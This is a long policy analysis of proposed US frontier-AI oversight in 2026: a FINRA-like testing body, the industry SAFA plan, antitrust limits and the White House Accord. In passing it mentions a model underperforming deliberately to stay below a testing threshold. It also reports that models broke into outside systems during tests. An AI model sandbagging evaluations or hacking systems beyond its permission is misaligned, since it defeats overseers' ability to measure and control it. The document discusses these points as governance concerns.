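### An invented model in the voluntary phase

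Suppose a company called Larkfield has trained a model called Heron and plans to release it on 1 June. The italics mark points that Hassabis leaves open.

1. Heron scores above the threshold on the qualifying benchmarks. *Who runs these tests, and can Larkfield dispute the result?*
2. Larkfield submits Heron on 2 May. It could also wait until 30 May, because Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days" and set no minimum. (Kahn's summary has "at least 30 days", which would be a much stricter rule.) *Does Larkfield have to supply a version without safeguards?*
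3. Working with a national laboratory, the testers find that Heron gives substantial help with making a dangerous virus. *Who decides whether that counts as a failure?*
4. Larkfield can repair Heron, delay it or release it on 1 June anyway. *Does the body tell the government or the public what it found?*
5. After release, someone discovers a critical weakness, and Larkfield works with the body to fix it. *What happens if Larkfield refuses?*

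### The same model when a pass is compulsory

If Heron is not ready until after the rules change, it must pass testing before Larkfield can deploy it in the United States.

1. Heron qualifies as a frontier model. Hassabis expects companies to enjoy the prestige of qualifying, but Larkfield now has a reason to keep Heron's scores just below the threshold. *Can the body cover a model that seems to be underperforming deliberately?*
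2. Larkfield submits Heron, and the testers are still working when the 30 days end. *Can Larkfield release the model, or must it wait?*
3. The body publishes its quarterly update during the review. *Does Heron have to pass the old tests or the new ones?*
4. Heron passes the cyber tests but fails the biological ones. *Does the body or a federal agency make the final decision, and could Larkfield release Heron to a few trusted customers?*
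5. Larkfield thinks the testers made a mistake. *Where can it appeal, and how quickly would it get an answer?*
6. Larkfield adds safeguards and submits Heron again. *Does a new 30-day review begin?*
7. Meanwhile, Larkfield's own engineers use Heron to write code, and customers abroad buy it. *Does the body have any say over a failed model outside the American market?*

Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals and fills in several of these gaps. Separate staff would enforce the rules and design the tests. If a developer disputed a finding, the developer and the body would first try to agree on a remedy. Formal cases would be rare, and the developer could appeal to the body's board, then the supervising agency, then a federal court. The private body would impose lighter measures, such as extra tests for a borderline model, and leave large fines and suspensions to the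 agency. Models used only internally would have to pass the tests too, so Larkfield's engineers could not keep working with Heron.

### When testing would become compulsory

Hassabis would make the change once the assessment protocol is "shown to be effective and robust", at which point formal rules "could quickly follow". He does not say who would judge the protocol, and he does not commit anyone to act on the judgement.

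The standards body would know its own tests best, but its power would grow greatly if it judged that they worked well enough to become mandatory. If developers were the judges, they would be deciding whether to bind themselves. A supervising agency is the obvious alternative, though its leaders may answer closely to the President. Whoever judges the tests, only Congress can require developers to pass them before release, because that takes a statute. If Congress waited until the voluntary phase was over, it would still face a fight over legislation even if the tests had been shown to work. A statute passed at the beginning could set the condition for making the tests mandatory and name who decides whether it has been met, so Congress would not have to vote again.

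#### Evidence from the voluntary phase

Real releases would supply too little evidence of how well the body detects dangerous models. Suppose a dozen developers each submit three models a year, and one model in 20 is dangerous. The body would receive about two dangerous models a year, or five or six in three years. If it caught five out of six, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 36 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Someone would also have to discover that it had missed the sixth. The sample would probably be unrepresentative too, since a developer with something to hide is less likely to volunteer. The body would therefore need to test itself on models with planted faults as well as on real releases.

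Quarterly updates make validation harder. If validation takes six months, the body may have changed its tests twice before the results arrive, and an opponent can object that nobody has validated the current version. It would be better to judge the error rates of successive versions together. Nguyen and colleagues want any standards body to admit that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. They would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result.

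#### Who would want to wait

A developer that expects to fail has an interest in delay. One that expects to pass might also prefer a voluntary scheme, because it could advertise a good result this year and ignore a bad one next year. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding rules, but OpenAI's shorter testing times and Anthropic's abandoned guarantee are consistent with that claim. Officials might also want to wait, since informal reviews let them bargain with each company separately.

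Some companies would want to hurry, because a developer that has already paid for good safety work gains if its competitors have to pay for it too.

The vague condition may have helped Hassabis win support from people who disagreed about where the scheme should lead. In May, Sacks phoned President Trump and "derailed" an earlier order on voluntary testing, according to an official quoted by the legal publication Lawfare. Sacks reportedly passed on a fear in the AI industry that voluntary reviews could become licensing. Hassabis openly proposes a compulsory stage, but anyone who dislikes it can hope that the condition is never met. This vagueness is a good reason to agree with Yoshua Bengio's demand for a clear roadmap.

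#### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | What would make testing compulsory | Who could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | A date in the statute | Congress, by changing the law |
| Capability threshold | A model reaches a set score on a dangerous skill | Whoever chooses or runs the test |
| Incident | An AI system causes serious harm | Whoever decides which incidents count |
| Agency finding | An agency declares the tests good enough | The agency, by doing nothing |

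A fixed date is the easiest to plan for and pushes the body to finish its work, but the European Union postponed its own dates when the standards were late. A capability threshold ties the rule more closely to the danger. But someone has to test a model to know whether it has crossed the threshold, so developers would need to submit models before the trigger could work reliably.

An incident trigger would repeat the history of the electricity grid, where a blackout led Congress to make standards binding. People would have to suffer harm first, and officials might then argue about whether it was serious enough. In a critique of OpenAI's June policy framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition.

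An agency finding comes closest to what Hassabis describes. The agency could weigh all the evidence, but it could also postpone the decision indefinitely.

Hassabis combines a duty to submit models for testing with a duty to pass, but Congress could separate the two. Only the duty to pass needs a reliable pass mark. Developers could have to submit their models before anyone had proved that the mark was right, because even an imperfect test can reveal a serious problem. OpenAI's framework shows what a duty to submit might look like alone. CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a rule is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases.

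Congress could require developers to submit AI systems for testing from a fixed date and to pass the tests from one year later, unless the agency published a finding that the tests were not ready. The agency could use that exception once, for perhaps six months. It would then have to decide publicly to postpone the rule and give its reasons, whereas Hassabis's wording would let the rule be postponed without any decision.

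### The Treasury plan and its rivals

On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC (carried in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it.

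The plan was partly a response to the improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June. It would have given both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards. Banks have good reason to fear AI-assisted hacking, so they might have insisted on strict cyber tests when developers wanted lenient ones. Banks would have had less reason to pay for tests for biological weapons.

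Bloomberg could not establish what tests the body would run, who would pay for it or what role the SEC would play. The SEC has no expertise in testing AI models.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American models and contributed to a fall in AI stocks. This competition led officials to work faster to give American developers clearer rules. Sacks, however, took Kimi K3 as a sign that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

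Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted outside testing but would give the authority to different institutions, as Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* explains. Amodei proposed a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block models from its first day. That would avoid both the wait for a proven protocol and the constitutional problems of a private regulator. But the government would have to build expertise it now lacks, and the agency's first decisions would have to rely on tests with unknown error rates.

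Altman compared his proposal to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A US-led international forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. This plan deals more directly with foreign developers than the others do, but it depends on agreement between governments and would probably take longer to set up.

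ARI (2026) proposed that the federal government, rather than a new private regulator, set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. Developers would still write and publish the frameworks themselves.

### Independence from the companies that pay

Nine days after the Hassabis essay, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy published a critique through the Council on Foreign Relations. They thought a body like FINRA could be a reasonable choice but identified five unsolved problems: independence, national security, legitimacy, access to models and skilled staff, and the weak science of measurement.

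Their main remedy for the first problem is to divide the work among separately funded institutions. MLCommons, an engineering group that develops AI benchmarks, could use money from developers to maintain shared testing tools. The research institute RAND, which has long experience with classified work, could evaluate models alongside civil-rights specialists such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. The people who define "safe" and "tested" would receive no industry money.

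Nguyen and colleagues do not identify a neutral source of funding for that last group. The cost should be modest, because defining standards takes fewer people than testing models. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million per specialist, a staff of thirty would cost $30 million a year. Congress could easily afford that, and the separation seems worth the cost.

Developers would also have to promise money and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models. A company that disliked a result could not then quietly withdraw one while still providing the other.

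Thomas relies more on the board to keep the body independent. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and he wants a similar public majority for AI. FINRA's record suggests that this is not enough. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, who said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than following the rules. Separate funding for standards would not fix that either; it would take a supervising agency willing to impose larger penalties itself.

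Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argued in a Roosevelt Institute paper on 23 September that a self-regulatory organisation should have only a narrow role. The private body could, for example, handle testing and auditing while a public agency makes the coercive decisions. Thomas would reply that companies will have little reason to lend an industry body their best people unless it has real responsibility. But a narrow role need not drive developers away, because they would still want to influence technical standards that an agency might use to block their models.

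### Smaller companies and open models

Hassabis exempts models below the frontier, which protects most start-ups and university researchers. A small company whose model crosses the threshold is a harder case. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have lawyers, security teams and contacts in government, and critics told Axios that rules written for safety could entrench them. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the Canadian developer Cohere objected to Anthropic's call for AI companies to set joint safety standards.

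The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had already warned that high fixed costs and scarce computing power make it hard to enter the AI market. 财联社's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites analysts who fear that compliance costs could be another barrier for small developers.

Thomas replies that these costs are tiny compared with the cost of frontier-scale computing. This is convincing for a company that trains a large model from scratch, but less so for one that cheaply improves someone else's open model until it crosses a benchmark threshold. A month's delay would also be harder on a start-up with only one model than on Google, which can keep selling its others. The body could help by testing a small company's first model for free and by giving the company the same deadline for a decision as its larger competitors.

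Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, so a realistic test would examine the model without them. An open model might therefore fail where an equally capable closed model passed. This difference in treatment would reflect a real difference in risk, but it could keep the most capable open models out of the American market. Hassabis promises open-source developers representation on the board but does not address this conflict.

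Thomas would put the duty on businesses that offer open models to American users. The supervising agency would test these models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A business could offer only registered models and would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened their safeguards. If a model failed, someone could propose a fix and pay for another test. This would work fairly well for cloud companies and large employers, which have something to lose. Thomas admits that it would do less about individual use. The declaration would probably not stop a criminal from running a downloaded model at home.

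Hassabis told Axios that open models could have much more dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear abilities within 18 months. If he is right, a rule about who may offer them commercially would deal with only part of the danger.

### Secrets and other countries

Nguyen and colleagues see a danger in giving the body too little protection against spies, but also in letting it become an outpost of the intelligence agencies. They would divide its findings into three levels from the first day:

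- The public could read general ratings.
- The developer would receive confidential findings about its own model.
- Only people with security clearance could see the details of the most dangerous abilities.

A small group inside the intelligence agencies would brief the body on current threats so that testers knew what to look for, but the government would not write the tests. This is a sensible compromise, although testers who learn which attack worries the government most may have little real freedom to choose a different one to test for.

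Secrecy makes it harder to win other countries' trust. Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate to accept an American body that AI companies pay for, so they would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. They would also protect money for studying AI's effects on privacy and other rights, since the public cares about more than weapons and cyberattacks. But Thomas points out that foreign nationals cannot get the American security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests. An allied representative might have to vote on a rating without seeing the evidence for it.

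Thomas would require foreign companies to follow the body's rules without giving them votes. He notes that foreign companies already list their shares in New York under rules they did not help write. He and Google prefer reciprocity in the long run, with each country testing its own developers' models and accepting the others' approvals. Countries would then need to trust one another's tests, but a government eager to help its own companies might run lenient tests.

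Access to the American market could give the body influence abroad even without such agreements. Kahn compares the body with the Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions on medicines many foreign regulators follow. He adds that this influence would be limited, because a government that builds a model for its own army does not need to sell it in the United States.

### Why the federal plan stalled

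Trump administration officials drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation and circulated it internally. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cites two people who had seen a draft. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order did not win enough support within the administration, and 财联社 reports that officials had in effect shelved it before the end of summer.

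The best-known opponent was Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who spoke to Trump by phone in the week of 17 August. Accounts differ on what he wanted. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that he advised Trump against the idea. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) reports that Trump made the call and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to abandon the plan, but wanted the body's leaders to share Trump's preference for light regulation. *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that he also argued that even a month's delay could endanger America's lead over China. That argument applies directly to Hassabis's 30-day review.

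Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new regulation. Ingham reports his view that market forces could manage the risks of AI. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the next day he called for lawmakers to regulate products that use AI instead of AI itself. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so a coordinated slowdown could reduce its sales. But there is no public evidence that Huang helped stop the draft order.

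Zuckerberg's call probably mattered, but it can't explain the whole failure. 财联社 also blames a lack of agreement within the industry and a change in the government's priorities. By early September, officials were considering either a body like FINRA or a voluntary rating scheme like the one American film studios use (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). A film rating warns audiences about a film's content but does not itself stop the studio from releasing it. An AI version could inform customers without creating the power Hassabis eventually wanted, to block a model.

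The administration also had less need for a new body than in July. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House on 4 August and agreed to a voluntary system of government reviews, which Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes. Officials could now examine models without ceding control to a private board, publishing their criteria or asking Congress for a law. The agreement did less for developers that wanted predictable rules, and by late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body without a government supervisor.

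## September to December 2026: an industry body without supervision and the White House accord

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies now planned to run the body without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

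OpenAI has confirmed only that the companies are working together. The name, the launch date and almost everything about SAFA's design come from unnamed people familiar with the plan. The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December.

### What SAFA would do

SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for auditors, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (2026), a Chinese news report. It would also work out what developers' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. This could be very useful because the 2023 promises of outside testing, for example, left each company to decide who counted as an expert and how much testing was enough.

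The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which does some of this testing now. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted SAFA to add its own. Leaving the testing to CAISI would at least let a public agency see the results, whereas SAFA would be judging the models of the three developers that founded it.

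SAFA would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. Thomas would have left this decision to a government agency. The planners expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round, though SAFA could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

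The group discussed well-known people for the top posts, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026). Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI. Both know the subject well, but METR might want SAFA to certify it as an auditor, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet contacted some of the candidates.

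### What SAFA would lose without a supervisor

SAFA's power, unlike FINRA's, would come only from agreements with its members. It could expel a developer, or perhaps sue one for breaking the membership agreement, but the developer could keep selling its models. A company that never joined could ignore SAFA. Stan noted in late September that nobody had set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

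A start-up whose model failed a SAFA test could not appeal to an agency like the SEC. Its only options would be SAFA's appeals procedure, if there was one, or an expensive lawsuit. People who thought SAFA had passed a dangerous model would have even less recourse, because no public official could order a new test or change the pass mark.

Independence from government also has advantages. A purely voluntary body would avoid most of the constitutional problems that private regulators face, and the President could not dismiss its leaders. But the White House reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it took any further action, so the plan was partly a response to official pressure.

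### Competition law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

Technical standards usually get this gentler treatment because they help buyers compare products and help products work together. The legal risk arises when competitors use a standard against a rival. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a company alleged that a gas industry association had refused to approve its burner after tests influenced by its competitors, and that utilities then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. SAFA could face a similar claim if it failed a start-up's model and the large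 cloud companies then refused to host the model.

Following the rules of a standards body is not a complete defence either. In *Allied Tube* (1988), a maker of steel electrical conduit helped pack a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted against approving plastic conduit. The tactic complied with the letter of the association's rules, but the Supreme Court refused to shield the company from antitrust liability.

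A 2004 law reduces the antitrust risk for organisations that develop standards through open and balanced procedures. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason. If they notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), they pay only a victim's actual losses rather than triple that amount. The law does not protect the companies taking part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be exposed. To qualify, SAFA would have to give other developers a real say.

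#### Why a joint slowdown is the hardest case

Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the idea. Any of them can lawfully slow down alone. But if they agreed to delay their next models, customers would get fewer products and wait longer for them, which would look much like an agreement to limit output.

Safety is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 a professional society defended its rule against engineers bidding against one another on price by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a private group could not overrule that choice by arguing that competition was harmful.

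The 1969 case against American carmakers is closer in form to an AI slowdown, because it also concerned an alleged agreement among competitors to develop something more slowly. The Justice Department accused the carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. That alleged agreement made the public less safe, whereas an AI slowdown is meant to make the public safer.

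Developers would probably find a common safety test much easier to defend than an agreement on release dates or on the amount of computing power for training. Under a common test, each company could still work as fast as it liked and release any model that passed. An agreement on dates or computing power would also require companies to check one another's plans, and sharing those plans could help them coordinate in other ways.

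#### When government supervision gives immunity

When Congress has not expressly exempted an agreement from antitrust law, courts look at what a public agency actually supervises, as two cases about the New York Stock Exchange show. In 1963 the Supreme Court let Texas securities dealers sue the Exchange for ordering its members, without explanation, to cut their private telephone lines to the dealers. The SEC had no power to review the Exchange's order. In 1975 the Court protected the Exchange's fixed commissions from an antitrust claim because the SEC could review and change them and had been doing so.

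SAFA would have no equivalent of the SEC to supervise it. A state could do so instead, but SAFA would have immunity from antitrust law only if that supervision were active. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied this immunity to a North Carolina dental board that had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, because practising dentists controlled the board and the state did not actively supervise it.

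Encouragement from officials does not give companies antitrust immunity. In a 1940 case, oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support prices argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and approved of them. The Supreme Court held that this gave the companies no immunity, because they had not obtained the approval that Congress required. A White House request that AI developers agree among themselves would not protect them either.

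One possible solution is the Defense Production Act, which lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies that help national defence. It gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims if they follow strict procedures. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Using it to hold a product back would be new, and President Trump, who has called warnings about AI "hoaxes", seems unlikely to try.

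Companies have asked for a broader antitrust exemption so that they can agree on limits to AI development. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity in also asking for more regulation. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision has left his agency as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. Whether federal officials sue over a slowdown might therefore depend on whether the President likes it. Even if they don't sue, competitors and customers could sue for triple damages, and Gomez's complaint suggests who might bring the first lawsuit.

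### The Accord of 29 September

Five days after the report on SAFA, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which consists of one page of text and one page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although Microsoft had agreed in May to give CAISI its models and Amazon had found the weakness that led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. Zuckerberg and Huang signed after resisting new regulation all summer, which suggests that the Accord demands little.

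Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the document, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They must also stop models from hacking systems "in unintended ways".
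2. **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent organisation assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A committee of independent directors.** It receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The promise about hacking, the most concrete sentence in the document, followed the incidents that summer in which models from several companies broke into outside systems during tests.

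The auditor examines the company's controls, so a developer could keep every promise without letting an outsider test a particular model before release. The Accord gives the auditor no power to publish findings, fine a company or delay a model. Acting on the findings is left to the directors, who may not be able to make the company comply. Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace board members who oppose him. The Accord provides only that directors should receive the auditor's reports, whereas since 2002 American law has required the independent directors of listed companies to choose the financial auditor.

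Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which SAFA might do for at least three of them. The Accord also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into laws or regulations. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) says the administration is already considering this, but the Accord sets no date or condition for it.

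Amodei and David Sacks, who both knew the negotiations well, judged the Accord differently. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Cato Institute's Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the Accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left important questions unanswered.

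### The first deadlines

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some after its AI task force met the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He supervised FINRA as chairman of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. Ferguson, who would decide whether to bring an FTC case against these companies, is a vice chair, so he also helps to negotiate their promises.

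Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates:

| Commitment | Date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Its size, and whether it can delay a release |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and when the audit ends |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Which controls it must cover |
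| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Whether the companies' standards must match, and whether the public can read them |
| Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor has not yet examined anything. Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The Accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so an accounting firm that reviews paperwork might count as much as a specialist laboratory that attacks the model. SAFA plans to write qualifications for auditors, but the companies will probably have chosen theirs before SAFA exists.

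The board review is even less certain, because the companies only "aim" to hold it by the end of January. It may also come too early to be useful, since the minimum standards are due on the same day.

### Independent standards or a government regulator

Twelve days before the Accord, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued for private standards and outside auditors in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026). His main objection to a federal regulator is that the President would control it. Trump had just posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Gadinis writes that, after *Slaughter*, every plan for an AI agency ends with an official whom the President can dismiss.

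Gadinis also thinks companies have already built much of what a regulator would ask for. DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts before releasing AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Microsoft's reviewers have handled more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019 and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. METR spent a month in the spring of 2026 with unreleased models at four developers. The companies lack someone independent to check that they followed their own procedures, and a written standard to check them against.

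His proposed model comes from accounting. The accountancy profession set up an international committee in 1973 to write accounting standards, and for about 25 years it worked like a club. The SEC then refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. From 2001 a new board had full-time members who gave up their links with firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to the body, but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

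This is a good design for SAFA to copy, but the history supports government involvement more than Gadinis's headline suggests. The accountants reformed their organization because a public regulator withheld something they wanted. Their standards matter because laws require companies to publish accounts that follow them, and in the United States another public regulator inspects the auditors. AI has no equivalent of these laws. A group of governments with a veto over SAFA's board might protect it from any one president, but the companies would need a reason to accept the veto. Recognition of SAFA's tests under the European Code of Practice could be one.

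The Accord supplies only half of what Gadinis wanted, because companies have to hire auditors but the auditors have no common standard to apply.

Critics of self-regulation worry that such arrangements will delay binding rules. According to 华尔街见闻, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public fears by creating new bodies, which may not solve the underlying problem. A November plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would take the key decisions away from companies. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards, modelled on the levels for nuclear material and dangerous germs, and the safeguards required at each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as Pentagon staff work inside weapons factories, which would give them much better access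 than an auditor who visits at the end of a project.

It is hard to show that the Accord itself has delayed a law, because bipartisan talks in the Senate had already stalled by the day it was signed. But Sacks's reaction shows how opponents of regulation can use it, and a senator who wants to wait can now ask to see the audits first. The audits have no set end date, so the delay could be long.

Voluntary work can also prepare the way for a law, as NERC's measurable standards and draft legislation did for the electricity grid. The six signatories have not jointly proposed anything similar. If they published their minimum standards and the audit results, Congress would at least have a starting point for legislation.

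### How a promise could become enforceable

Existing law can sometimes punish a company for breaking a voluntary promise, but only if the promise is specific and someone with the power to sue chooses to do so.

The FTC (2026) told the Senate that it has to protect consumers and promote competition across most of the economy. It can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. The agency would struggle to show that a claim of "robust" controls was deceptive, but it could more easily act against a company that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor. The December deadlines therefore made the Accord somewhat more enforceable.

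A company may still pay very little for a first offence, because the FTC usually obtains an order against it and can seek civil penalties only if the company breaks that order. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it, which shows that the method can be powerful but slow.

The FTC has used its powers against sellers of AI products, though apparently not against a frontier developer for breaking a safety promise. Ferguson told Congress in April that the agency would pursue deceptive claims about AI but should not become a general AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that allegedly helped users produce fake reviews. National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026) treats this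 as part of a wider retreat. The Rytr case did not involve a broken promise, so it is weak evidence of how the FTC would treat a false claim to have passed an audit.

Securities law bars companies that sell shares from misleading investors about important facts. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Such a warning mostly protects the company, because it makes it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told. But a company can still be liable if it describes a danger as hypothetical when the harm has already happened. If an auditor had found that a developer's controls did not work, a prospectus warning that they "might" fail could be misleading.

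Investors who buy in a public offering do not have to prove that the company lied on purpose, so a developer that is about to list its shares faces the most legal pressure. OpenAI has delayed its offering. In 2024 the SEC fined two small investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI, but neither had anything to do with frontier models. *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, by Hodgkins, a lawyer at Covington, describes a drastic decline in the agency's enforcement since it began to concentrate on fraud. That focus would still cover a deliberate lie about a safety audit but might not cover a careless omission.

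The Accord would probably fail as a contract, because it is vague and the companies receive nothing definite in return. A bank that buys access to a model could write the same promises into its own contract with the developer, along with a right to see the audit report and to end the contract if the developer withholds it. SAFA could write similar promises into its membership terms. Members would then owe those duties to SAFA, but SAFA depends on three large companies for money and might hesitate to sue one of them.

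An insurer can demand an audit before it covers a developer, and can refuse to pay if the developer lied about the result. This worked well for nuclear power, but AI developers are not required to carry insurance. Some American insurers have moved to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and an insurer that does not cover AI damage has no reason to inspect the model.

**Procurement.** The government could require an audit in every contract to buy AI. A supplier that knowingly lied about having one could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, and an employee who exposed the lie could receive a share. The Justice Department has already used the Act against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity. Military contracts would be an obvious place to start, because *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* finds that AI has no equivalent of the safety reviews and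 independent testing that a new weapon must pass. It adds that legal protections written for makers of traditional weapons can shield AI companies from responsibility even for risks they should have foreseen.

In early 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power to press Anthropic to drop limits on military uses of its models. Government purchasing is an unreliable way to enforce safety promises when the buyer wants fewer restrictions.

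The Commerce Department used a more direct method in June, when it kept the right to restore its export controls if Anthropic broke its new security commitments. Unlike the Accord, those commitments have a clear penalty and an agency ready to impose it. But they rest on a disputed reading of export law and bind only Anthropic.
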